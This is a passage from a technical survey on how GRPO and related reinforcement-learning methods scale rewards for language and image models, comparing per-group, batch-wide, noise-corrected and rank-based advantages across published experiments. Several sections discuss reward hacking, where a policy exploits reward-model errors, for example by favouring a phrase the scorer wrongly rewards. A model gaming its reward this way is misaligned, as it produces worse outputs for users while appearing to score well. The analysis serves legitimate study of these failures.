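There is nevertheless a good argument for taking larger steps on prompts with low reward variance. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) make this argument for 0/1 rewards in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p), which is small when the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails. They prove that the gradient for such a problem changes slowly as the parameters move, so a larger step is safe, and dividing by the standard deviation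 makes the step larger. In tests on GSM8K and MATH, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no statistically clear difference at 7 billion parameters. The proof assumes that the trainer knows the exact gradient for each problem, so it does not address noise in the scores.

*MMR1* (2025), a study of reasoning about images and text, argues that prompts with higher reward variance still guarantee larger expected improvements under GRPO. This can be true even when updates are the same size, because a given change in the policy raises the average score by more points when the scores are farther apart. For a small step, other things equal, doubling the spread doubles the expected gain in points with GRPO's division by the standard deviation and quadruples it without that division.

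That effect is too small to explain the GRPO runs with Llama-3.2-1B. RM-Gemma-2B's spread was only 13% larger than that of the reward model with the lowest variance, yet its score rose twice as much. The larger spread cannot have enlarged the updates either, because Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes the advantages +1 and −1, however far apart the two scores are. Some other property must have made RM-Gemma-2B's score easier to raise.

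### Widening the scores and selecting prompts

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) changes the scores before GRPO uses them. For each group, it finds the scores with the largest possible variance that keep the responses in the same order, stay within fixed limits and preserve the mean, weighted by each response's probability under the reference policy. Some responses move to the upper limit, some to the lower limit, and any others share one value in between.

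For example, suppose four equally probable responses score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and the limits are 0 and 1.

| | Lowest | Second lowest | Second highest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Adjusted score | 0 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO advantage, original | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| GRPO advantage, adjusted | −1.06 | −0.94 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

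The adjustment makes the standard deviation 43 times larger, but GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so only the change in relative spacing remains. The theorem about reward variance therefore does not directly explain why the method should speed up GRPO.

Yang and colleagues did find faster improvement. They trained Pythia on UltraFeedback prompts with each of two reward models, with eight responses per group and four runs per method. After the same number of steps, ArmoRM scored the policies trained on adjusted scores clearly higher than those trained with ordinary GRPO. This may be because a nearly two-valued reward limits the influence of a single extreme score. However, the method also turns the gap of 0.01 between the two middle responses in the example into a gap of 0.94, so a tiny scoring error there can move a response to the other side of the gap.

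A developer can also choose prompts by the spread of their scores, without changing the scores. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes this for a family of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The team used GRPO with a reward model to improve qualities such as helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness, and trained first on the prompts whose responses varied most in score. With per-group scaling, this ordering changes when the policy is trained on a prompt but not how much the prompt counts in its batch.

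Wang and colleagues go further in *RAGEN-2* and discard prompts with low reward variance. At each step, they rank the prompts by variance and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for a chosen share of the total. They had found that the reward's contribution to the gradient grew with the variance, while the contribution of the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed constant, so these two terms dominated the update on low-variance prompts. Filtering improved the agents' performance, though none of the tasks used a learned reward model.

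With a learned reward model, a wide score spread is weaker evidence that a prompt is useful. For example, Skywork V1's scores for the five Wimbledon answers would give that prompt high priority, even though all five answers are correct. Selecting prompts by spread works best when the reward model's errors are similar in size across prompts, because a wide spread then mostly reflects differences in quality.

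### Where GRPO's updates come to rest

The division affects both the speed of training and the policy that training leads to. Bay and Yearick attribute the change in GRPO's objective to the division, not the baseline. With 0/1 rewards the change is mild. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO then maximizes an increasing function of p, the probability of a correct answer. The best policy for each problem is therefore still the one that always answers correctly. For very large groups the function is 2·arcsin(√p), whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), the factor that the division introduces.

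With three or more distinct scores, two policies can have the same average score and different spreads. The scaled update is then generally not the gradient of any single objective. It is still possible to find the policies at which the updates stop, called stationary policies. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive them for GRPO with its KL penalty, leaving clipping aside. Every response that a stationary policy can produce satisfies

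π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) / (1 − A(y)/β)

where A(y) is the average advantage of response y when the policy itself writes the rest of the group. (Their formula also subtracts the policy's overall average advantage, but this is zero because the advantages in every group sum to zero.) A response with a positive advantage becomes more probable than under the reference policy, and one with a negative advantage becomes less probable. No response can keep an average advantage of β or more.

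In standard training on human feedback, the best policy is instead proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r/β). GRPO's formula replaces the score r with the scaled advantage, and the exponential with 1/(1 − z). At a β of 0.04, a response with an average advantage of −1 has z = −25, so it keeps 1/26 of its reference probability. A weight of exp(−25) would divide that probability by about 70 billion, before the probabilities are normalized.

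The different weighting comes from how GRPO differentiates its KL penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, q − log q − 1 equals the divergence of the policy from the reference policy. But the trainer treats the sampled responses as fixed when it computes the gradient, and Vojnovic and Yun show that this gives the gradient of the reverse divergence, that of the reference policy from the policy. They recover the standard objective by multiplying each penalty term by the probability ratio ρ, which restores the exponential, and dropping the division, which restores the score itself, apart from a factor of (G − 1)/G.

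The formula is simplest for groups of two. The response with the higher score has an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so A(y) is the probability that y outscores another response from the policy minus the probability that it loses. Only pairwise comparisons matter, and the size of the score gap drops out entirely. (Later methods use comparisons and win rates deliberately.)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives the better-scoring one a probability of 10%, and β is 0.04, the value used for DeepSeekMath. The final probability of the better-scoring response is as follows.

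| Score gap | Chance that a person prefers it | Standard objective | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 12.5% | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 57.5% | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | over 99.9% | 96.4% | 99.9% |

With the standard objective, a score gap of 0.01 between two responses barely changes the policy, whereas GRPO makes the better-scoring response nearly certain, even though people would be almost evenly split. GRPO does this because a deterministic reward model always ranks the two responses the same way, however small the gap. If a freshly sampled human judgment decided each comparison instead, the better-scoring response would win 50.2% of the time, and the same formula would give it a final probability of 11.2%.

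The reference policy also has little influence at this value of β. Vojnovic and Yun prove that the better-scoring response ends with a probability of at least 1 − β in groups of two and at least 1/(1 + β²) in very large groups, if its reference probability is not zero. These bounds describe only the point where training converges, and in practice training usually stops well before then. They also treat the probabilities for each prompt as freely adjustable, whereas a real policy shares its parameters across prompts.

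### The KL coefficient no longer depends on the score scale

If scores aren't divided by their standard deviation, multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL coefficient β by 10. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation within each group, so the same multiplication has practically no effect. In GRPO, β therefore sets the penalty on divergence relative to the standard deviation of the scores.

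For very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun express this as an effective coefficient β·σ, since dividing the reward by the score spread σ is equivalent to multiplying β by σ. The earlier groups with scores of 2.00 to 2.03 and 0 to 3 had spreads of 0.0112 and 1.12. With β at 0.04, their effective coefficients would be about 0.00045 and 0.045. Per point of score, the KL penalty is a hundred times weaker on the prompt with close scores, where errors of a given size distort the ranking most. The penalty also weakens during training, because the spread shrinks as the policy concentrates on fewer responses.

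This makes it easier to swap reward models under GRPO, because a difference in their overall scales does not require a new β. But a β chosen for GRPO does not carry over to unscaled training. If the typical spread is 5 points, removing the division makes the reward about five times stronger relative to the penalty, so β must rise about fivefold to restore the balance on a typical prompt. No single β can restore it on every prompt, because the spread varies between prompts.

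## Other ways to scale the advantage

GRPO's formula involves choosing which mean to subtract from a score and which standard deviation to divide by. Most alternatives change one or both of these choices. The table applies four combinations to a batch of the two prompts from the earlier example, one with closely spaced scores and one with widely spaced ones.

| Method | Advantage | Scores 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 | Scores 0, 1, 2, 3 |
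|---|---|---|---|
| Per-group scaling (GRPO) | (r − group mean) / group's standard deviation | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| No scaling (Dr. GRPO) | r − group mean | −0.015, −0.005, +0.005, +0.015 | −1.5, −0.5, +0.5, +1.5 |
| Batch-wide scaling (REINFORCE++) | (r − batch mean) / batch's standard deviation | +0.29, +0.30, +0.32, +0.33 | −2.11, −0.91, +0.29, +1.49 |
| Group centering, then batch-wide scaling | (r − group mean) / standard deviation of all centered scores | −0.019, −0.006, +0.006, +0.019 | −1.90, −0.63, +0.63, +1.90 |

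### No scaling

Liu and colleagues designed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") for mathematics problems with rule-based verifiers. They objected to dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards because this gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. They note that other reinforcement learning methods also normalize advantages, but usually over a whole batch, which doesn't change the relative weights of the questions.

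Bay and Yearick calculate that, for 0/1 rewards, a prompt's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation under GRPO and to the square of that under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, a prompt with one correct response therefore counts 66% as much as an evenly split one under GRPO and 44% as much under Dr. GRPO.

The main benefit Liu and colleagues report is fewer overlong incorrect responses, which relates to Dr. GRPO's other change, no longer dividing by response length. Their experiments used no learned reward model and no KL penalty, so they provide little evidence about scaling preference scores.

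### Batch-wide scaling

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes the standard deviation over the whole training batch, which typically holds 1,024 or more responses. Its basic algorithm samples one response per prompt, subtracts the batch's mean score and divides by the standard deviation.

Without a group, the algorithm cannot compare a response with others to the same prompt. In the table, batch-wide scaling gives all four responses in the close group a positive advantage because their scores are above the batch's average. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, that average has little meaning because scores on different prompts are not comparable. The arbitrary score differences between prompts add noise to the update but do not change its average direction.

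A second version of REINFORCE++ avoids this problem by subtracting the group's mean, then dividing by the standard deviation of the centered scores across the batch, which might contain 256 prompts with four responses each. Every prompt has the same divisor, so the prompts' relative weights are the same as with no scaling, and small gaps stay small. With no scaling, the right KL coefficient β depends on the overall scale of the scores, but here, as in GRPO, it does not.

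A single badly scored prompt can dominate the batch, as it can with no scaling. Skywork V1's scores for the five correct Wimbledon answers have a standard deviation of 7.2. If a batch had 32 groups of equal size and the other 31 each had a standard deviation of 1, the Wimbledon prompt would account for 63% of the total squared advantage. It would also raise the common divisor from 1 to 1.6, which would shrink the advantages on every other prompt.

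### The argument that per-group scaling is biased

Hu and colleagues support their method with a proof. They write the scores for one prompt as r_i = θ + ε_i, where θ is the prompt's true average and ε_i is a normally distributed deviation with variance σ². The deviation ε_i is the correct advantage for response i. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation D, but D itself depends on ε_i. In a group of N responses,

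E[D² | ε_i] = ((N − 1)² / N²) · σ² + ((N − 1) / N²) · ε_i²

A response with an unusually high score therefore increases D, the divisor for its own advantage. With σ = 1 and four responses, the expected value of D² is 0.56 if ε_i is 0 and 2.25 if ε_i is 3, so the divisor is about twice as large for the high-scoring response. No response in a group of four can have an advantage above √3, or about 1.73, however far it outscores the others.

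The proof is correct, but it uses a strict definition of bias, under which an estimate is unbiased only if its expected value equals ε_i. Batch-wide scaling is also biased by this definition, because it gives approximately ε_i/σ. However, its divisor is nearly constant, so it does not compress exceptional scores. Compressing them can be useful with a learned reward model, since an exceptional score may be an error.

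The proof also covers only one prompt at a time, so it does not address the amplification of small score gaps. As the group grows, D approaches σ and the bias disappears, but the amplification remains.

### The REINFORCE++ reward-model experiment

Hu and colleagues tested the one-response version on general chat, comparing four algorithms on Arena-Hard. The policy was a Llama-3-8B model already trained to follow instructions, which they trained further on 20,000 prompts. The reward model was a Bradley–Terry model trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs.

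| Algorithm | Responses per prompt | Divisor | Arena-Hard score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | Batch's standard deviation | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | Group's standard deviation | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | None | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 2 | None | 45.1 | 805 |

ReMax uses its second response, generated by always taking the most probable next token, as the baseline. GRPO's reward rose quickly during training, but its KL divergence from the reference policy rose much faster than that of REINFORCE++. Hu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which GRPO exploited errors in the reward model, and they credit REINFORCE++'s batch-wide scaling with avoiding it.

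The final scores do not support the interpretation that GRPO exploited the reward model. Reward hacking should make responses worse than their rewards indicate, yet GRPO's policy did as well on Arena-Hard as the REINFORCE++ policy. GRPO did move farther from the reference policy to reach the same quality. That is a disadvantage if the reward model becomes less reliable with distance, but the distance alone is not evidence of reward hacking.

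The scaling may not explain the difference in divergence either, because the algorithms apply the KL penalty differently. The gradient of GRPO's penalty pushes a token's log-probability back with a strength of 1 − q, which never exceeds 1. Here q is again the ratio of the reference policy's probability to the current policy's. REINFORCE++ subtracts β log(1/q) from the reward, so its penalty has a strength of log(1/q), which has no upper limit. For a token that has become a hundred times as probable as under the reference policy, the strengths are 0.99 and 4.6 before multiplying by β. GRPO's penalty therefore resists large increases in probability less than REINFORCE++'s does, regardless of the scaling.

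REINFORCE++ divides both the reward and the penalty by the same standard deviation, whereas GRPO divides only the reward, so the same β can produce different penalties. The algorithms also used different baselines because they sampled different numbers of responses.

RLOO, which omits the division, is a closer comparison with GRPO because both sampled four responses per prompt. RLOO scored 2.2 points lower than GRPO. This single result has no uncertainty range, but it gives no sign that the division hurt GRPO. Running GRPO with only the divisor changed would be a much better test.

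### Scaling by preference group

A developer can also choose a divisor between the single prompt and the whole batch. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, a study from Apple, divide users into clusters with similar preferences. Their method, P-GRPO, compares each reward with all the past rewards for the user's cluster p:

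A = (r − μ_p) / σ_p

Here μ_p and σ_p are the running mean and standard deviation for that cluster. If technical readers usually give low rewards, a moderate reward from one of them can still count as a success.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict which film a user would watch next, using the MovieLens-1M dataset. Accuracy was 75.7% with P-GRPO and 71.9% with GRPO. A version that computed each cluster's statistics only from the current batch reached 73.7%, perhaps because a batch contains few examples from rare clusters. P-GRPO with a single cluster, which the researchers consider equivalent to REINFORCE++, received lower rewards than P-GRPO with ten. Assigning users to the ten clusters at random removed the benefit.

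The rewards in these experiments measured correct predictions, valid formatting or similarity to a reference text, so a given score meant the same thing for every prompt. A preference model's scores aren't comparable across prompts in this way, and P-GRPO does not subtract each prompt's mean reward. If a reward model scores every response to one prompt two points higher, P-GRPO raises all their advantages. Subtracting the prompt's mean reward before dividing by σ_p would avoid this, but it would also remove the comparison with the cluster's usual reward.

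### Correcting for a known error rate

Changing the divisor affects how much a scoring error counts but does not correct it. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, try to correct the errors on average. They assume that every response is either right or wrong, and that the scorer sometimes gives the wrong verdict. The false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the chance that it accepts a wrong response, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the chance that it rejects a correct one. If r̃ is the observed 0/1 reward, the corrected reward is

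r̂ = (r̃ − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

Suppose ρ⁺ is 0.2 and ρ⁻ is 0.3. An accepted response then receives a reward of 1.6 and a rejected one −0.4. A correct response is accepted 70% of the time, so its average reward is 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1. A wrong response is accepted 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. Some individual verdicts are still wrong, but the average reward equals the true one.

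Per-group scaling cancels this correction. The formula subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, and GRPO's own subtraction and division undo both, leaving the advantages unchanged.

GRPO therefore needs a different divisor. The wrong verdicts add variance to the rewards, so El Mansouri and colleagues estimate that extra variance and subtract it:

Z = Var(r̂) − [ m · ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − m) · ρ⁺(1 − ρ⁺) ] / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)²

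where m is the group's mean corrected reward. They then divide by √Z. With the error rates above, the corrected rewards for a problem that the policy solves half the time have a standard deviation of about 1, compared with 0.5 for the true rewards. For a problem that it solves 5% of the time, the figures are 0.84 and 0.22. Ordinary scaling thus shrinks the useful part of the update by a factor of two on the easier problem and nearly four on the harder one. The new divisor restores both, but only approximately, because the experiments estimated Z from groups of five.

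The researchers tested the correction on GSM8K with two mathematics reward models, converting positive scores to 1 and negative scores to 0. To estimate the models' error rates, they set aside 20% of the training data and made half of the correct answers wrong. One reward model, based on Llama 3.1, had a false-positive rate of 22% and a false-negative rate of 32%. The other, AceMath-7B-RM, had rates of 2% and 39%.

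| Policy | Reward model | Algorithm | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-based | Dr. GRPO | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | Dr. GRPO | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-based | Dr. GRPO | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath | Dr. GRPO | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-based | GRPO | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | GRPO | 72.4% | 75.2% |

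On programming problems, the correction with Dr. GRPO added 1.5 points for the Qwen model and 0.1 for the Llama model.

Accuracy rose in every case, but the correction may not be the reason. The researchers used the same pair of error rates for all prompts, so in Dr. GRPO the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻), which is 2.2 for the Llama-based reward model and 1.7 for AceMath. A developer could get the same advantages without knowing the error rates, by strengthening the reward relative to the KL penalty.

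The GRPO results vary too much between runs to be conclusive. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran GRPO with the corrected reward but the ordinary divisor. This should be identical to GRPO without the correction, yet accuracy was 3.7 points lower with the Llama-based reward model and 0.8 points higher with AceMath. They attribute the drop to the missing variance adjustment, but under the formula it cannot have that effect. If runs of the same algorithm can differ by 3.7 points, gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points may be due to chance.

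### Flipped labels and preference scores

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that wrong 0/1 verdicts lower the accuracy at which GRPO settles, but Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find that they only slow learning, as long as the scorer accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones. The results differ because El Mansouri and colleagues include a KL penalty, and a weaker reward reaches a balance with that penalty sooner. Without the penalty, even a weak reward eventually drives the share of wrong responses to zero. Rad and colleagues confirmed the predicted threshold by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificially flipped rewards. The model's accuracy rose when the scorer was better than chance and fell when it was worse.

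Neither theory fits preference scores well. A story is not simply right or wrong, so there is no true label to flip. Converting scores to 0 and 1 requires a threshold, which is arbitrary for a Bradley–Terry model because its scores have no fixed zero. The conversion also discards the size of the score gaps.

The larger problem is that both theories assume a fixed error rate for all wrong responses to a prompt, while a reward model's errors depend on the text. Suppose it accepts 70% of good replies and 20% of bad ones overall, but accepts every bad reply that begins with a certain phrase. The overall rates look favorable, yet the policy can earn more reward by using that phrase than by writing good replies. As the phrase becomes common, the error rates change, so an estimate from before training is no longer valid. Neither correction formula can distinguish replies that exploit the error from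 good ones.

### Evidence for keeping per-group scaling

The recommendation study *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* provides evidence on both sides. Its Llama-3.2-3B run with fractional rewards diverged, and the responses also grew from 150 tokens to more than 400. A run with 0/1 rewards and the same per-group scaling remained stable, so the fractional rewards contributed to the failure, as expected from the amplification argument.

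With batch-wide scaling, the model kept improving on the fractional reward past the point where the other run had failed, but training was not entirely stable. The KL divergence jumped several times, once to 10.6, and the model's lists later grew beyond the intended 20 titles.

The results differed for Qwen3.5-2B, which the researchers trained with small additional rewards and a token limit to control the length of its lists. They measured recall, the share of the titles people named that appeared in the model's top 20.

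| Reward for a title | Per-group scaling | Batch-wide scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if one randomly chosen person named it | 20.97% | 20.43% |
| Share of people who named it | 22.53% | 21.95% |
| 1 if anyone named it | 22.53% | 21.84% |

Per-group scaling was better by 0.5 to 0.7 points with all three rewards, including the fractional one, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. With larger models and the reward in the last row, the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other at 4 and 9 billion parameters, and batch-wide scaling was 0.45 points better with Llama-3.1-8B.

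### Which scaling suits which reward

For 0/1 rewards, the choice of scaling matters relatively little, and there is a reasonable case for GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, very easy and very hard problems contribute 24.7% of the gradient with this division and 13.9% without it. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled. Giving rare successes this extra weight makes sense when the verifier is accurate. However, Hu and colleagues found that group centering with batch-wide scaling did slightly better than GRPO on mathematics problems that required Python tools, averaging 24.1% accuracy against 22.6%, though that version also used a different KL penalty.

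The best evidence about the divisor for a learned reward model is the Meta ablation, in which removing the division improved results. Group centering followed by batch-wide scaling should keep that benefit while making β easier to set, though neither the Meta ablation nor the REINFORCE++ chat experiment tested this combination. This combination also calls for limiting extreme scores, as Hu and colleagues do, so that one prompt cannot dominate the batch. A developer with several reward models can also scale each reward separately before adding them.

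A common divisor is the better choice if the reward model's errors are about the same size on every prompt, while per-group scaling is better if they grow in proportion to the score spread. A developer can check this before training by having people compare responses within groups with narrow and wide score spreads, and measuring how often they agree with the reward model's ranking in each case.

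## Comparing responses within the group

All the scaling rules so far use the size of the gaps between scores and differ in how much weight they give it. Another family of methods ignores the size and uses only which responses beat which others in the same group. GRPO already does this with groups of two, where dividing by the standard deviation makes the two advantages +1 and −1. With larger groups, a developer has to decide which responses to compare and how to turn the results into advantages.

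### From comparisons to advantages

The most thorough approach is to compare every pair. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, do this for image generation. A pairwise judge, a model that looks at two images together, picks the better one. Each image's reward is its win rate:

w_i = (number of other images that image i beats) / (G − 1)

Pref-GRPO then applies GRPO's usual formula to the win rates, including the division by their standard deviation.

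*Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares responses using an ordinary reward model. Its method, GPRS, scores each response once. A response's reward is the share of scores in the group, including its own, that its score equals or exceeds. GPRS then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

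In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduce bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO), which picks one response at random as a temporary reference and uses a pairwise judge to compare the others with it. A response that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and one that doesn't gets −1. If the reference is nearly the best response, almost the whole group gets −1, so BRPO drops groups with very lopsided results, which in a group of 16 means at least 13 with the same sign. If the judge ranks consistently, roughly 40% of random references would trigger this filter.

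*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the responses in a group by a knockout tournament. The policy writes one response by always taking the most probable next token, and the judge compares each of the others with it. The results seed a bracket that pairs the strongest response with the weakest, so that two good responses are unlikely to meet early. A response's rank depends on how many rounds it survives, and average scores break ties. ArenaRL converts the ranks into evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0 and standardizes them as GRPO does.

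The table gives the number of comparisons for each method. The last column assumes a judge that ranks four responses consistently and, for BRPO, a reference that is the second best of the four.

| Method | Comparisons for a group of G | G = 8 | G = 16 | Advantages, best response to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pref-GRPO | G(G − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| GPRS | none (G separate scores) | 0 | 0 | +0.375, +0.125, −0.125, −0.375 |
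| BRPO | G − 1 | 7 | 15 | +1, reference, −1, −1 |
| ArenaRL | 2G − 2 | 14 | 30 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

Comparing all pairs takes less time than these counts suggest because the comparisons can run in parallel. Wang and colleagues measured 7 seconds of reward computation per training step for groups of 8 and 22 seconds for groups of 16. Scoring each response separately took 3 and 5 seconds, respectively.

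### What a ranking changes

If a reward model gives every response a different score, the win rates computed from those scores are evenly spaced ranks. The next table compares GRPO's advantages with rank-based advantages for four groups of scores.

| Scores | GRPO | Standardized ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
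| 0, 1, 2, 30 | −0.66, −0.58, −0.50, +1.73 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

Ranking helps with the outlier in the third row. Under GRPO, the score of 30 raises the mean so far that the second-best response gets almost the same negative advantage as the worst. Ranking restores the difference between them. It also lowers the top response's advantage, but only from 1.73 to 1.34, so a response with a mistakenly high score still gets the strongest reinforcement. The reduction can be greater in larger groups. In a group of eight, an outlier's advantage can reach 2.65 under GRPO, while the top-ranked response gets only 1.53.

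Ranking also protects against a reward model whose scale drifts during training. GRPO already cancels a drift that shifts or stretches all the scores equally, as the second row shows. Ranks cancel any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, such as bunching near a ceiling. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites the unbounded range of reward-model scores as a reason to use ranks. That argument is stronger against methods that don't scale scores within each group than against GRPO, which does.

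The near tie in the last row is unaffected. Evenly spaced ranks between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.373 in every group of four, whether the responses differ greatly or hardly at all. If the four responses are equally good, their order is random, and the update is as large as for a group with a clear winner. Leaving out the division, as GPRS does, makes every update smaller by the same factor, so noisy prompts keep their share of the batch. Ranks also discard the information that would allow a trainer to give such prompts less weight. (Some methods add a diversity reward to pairwise rewards, which gives the policy something else to learn from a group of equals.)

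### A controlled test with images

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per group. They first used reward models that score each image separately. With one, HPSv2, the scores kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With another, UnifiedReward, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. They think this happened because GRPO magnifies small score gaps, a problem they call illusory advantage.

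Pref-GRPO avoided both problems, but it also used a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which compares images directly. The improvement could have come from comparing images or from a better judge. To separate these effects, the researchers trained another model on win rates computed from the original UnifiedReward scores, where the image with the higher score won each comparison. This changed how the scores became rewards but kept the same reward model.

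| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score | ImageReward score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

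UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well the images match their prompts, and the last three columns are automated ratings of image quality. Converting the scores to win rates substantially reduced the drift toward dark images but improved the benchmarks much less. The conversion accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points that full Pref-GRPO gains over ordinary scores on UniGenBench, and the pairwise judge accounts for the other 5.14. On GenEval, the conversion accounts for 0.85 of 3.25 points.

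Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing images is the main source of stability and that the pairwise judge adds to it. The images they show support the claim about stability, since both runs used the same reward model. The benchmark scores suggest that a developer who wants better outputs, not only fewer artifacts, gains far more from the judge.

Pref-GRPO's explanation of why converting scores to win rates works is less convincing. Pref-GRPO argues that win rates vary more within a group than clustered scores do, so dividing by the standard deviation no longer magnifies small gaps. But the method divides the win rates by their own standard deviation, so a group of nearly identical images still produces a full-size update, and only the relative spacing of the advantages changes. A more plausible explanation is that ranks limited the influence of images with unusually high scores. If a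 few very dark images scored well above the rest, ordinary GRPO would have reinforced them more strongly than Pref-GRPO did. The paper did not test this explanation.

On test prompts, the model trained on win rates had a higher UnifiedReward score than the one trained on the scores themselves (3.20 against 3.14), so the conversion did not work by making the model optimize the reward less, either.

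In another run, Wang and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the pairwise judge's decisions. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the 63.62 from scoring each image separately. Each image takes part in seven comparisons, so a few random reversals largely average out. A consistent bias, such as a preference for dark images, would be a much harder test because it would not average out in this way.

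### Ranking the same scores for text

Zhu and colleagues compared GPRS with GRPO on two text tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering users in dialogues. They trained Llama3-8B and Pythia-2.8B with groups of four responses, then used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained models' responses with those from before reinforcement learning. Averaged over the two models, GPRS won 63.0% of the comparisons on summaries and 65.0% on dialogues, while GRPO won 55.0% and 55.6%. GPRS's results also varied less than GRPO's across reward models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

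The methods differed in the size of their advantages as well as in ranking. In a group of four, GPRS's advantages are about 3.6 times smaller than GRPO's. Both methods used a KL coefficient of 0.05, so the KL penalty was about 3.6 times stronger relative to the reward under GPRS. That alone could have reduced exploitation of the reward model. Running GRPO with a KL coefficient about 3.6 times larger would have tested this.

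*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also ranks an ordinary reward model's scores, but gives the best response an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, with the others evenly spaced between them. In groups of eight, these advantages are typically 31% larger than GRPO's. Choi and colleagues want to amplify small differences because they consider a reward model's ordering more reliable than its score gaps. Wang and colleagues blame the same amplification for reward hacking.

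When Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to summarize posts, their method needed only 100 steps to match the reward that GRPO reached by the end of training. A language-model judge preferred the summaries from that step to GRPO's final ones 52% of the time, so the two policies were about equally good and the main benefit was speed. Larger advantages could explain some of that speed, but not the GPRS result, because GPRS made the advantages smaller.

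Niu and colleagues found a similar benefit on writing tasks. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with two existing reward models, converting the scores to ranks improved results in most areas of the WritingBench benchmark. They also trained a reward model to order several responses at once, and using it improved results further in most areas.

### When a less accurate judge trains a better writer

Jia and colleagues trained two policies from Qwen3-32B-Base, mainly on Chinese writing tasks. They trained one using GRPO with an ordinary reward model, and the other using BRPO with a pairwise judge that writes a critique before scoring two responses. On a test set of cultural and creative writing, the reward model matched the annotated preferences 64.7% of the time and the judge 57.5%.

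The policy trained with the less accurate judge nevertheless wrote better, scoring 3.84 on the researchers' own prompts against 2.83 for the policy trained with GRPO. A separate reward model, which agreed closely with human ratings, assigned these scores. The GRPO policy had begun to produce unreadable text, although it did better on WritingBench (8.87 against 8.29). A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is weak evidence of how it will handle the strange text that a policy may produce as it is trained to raise its score.

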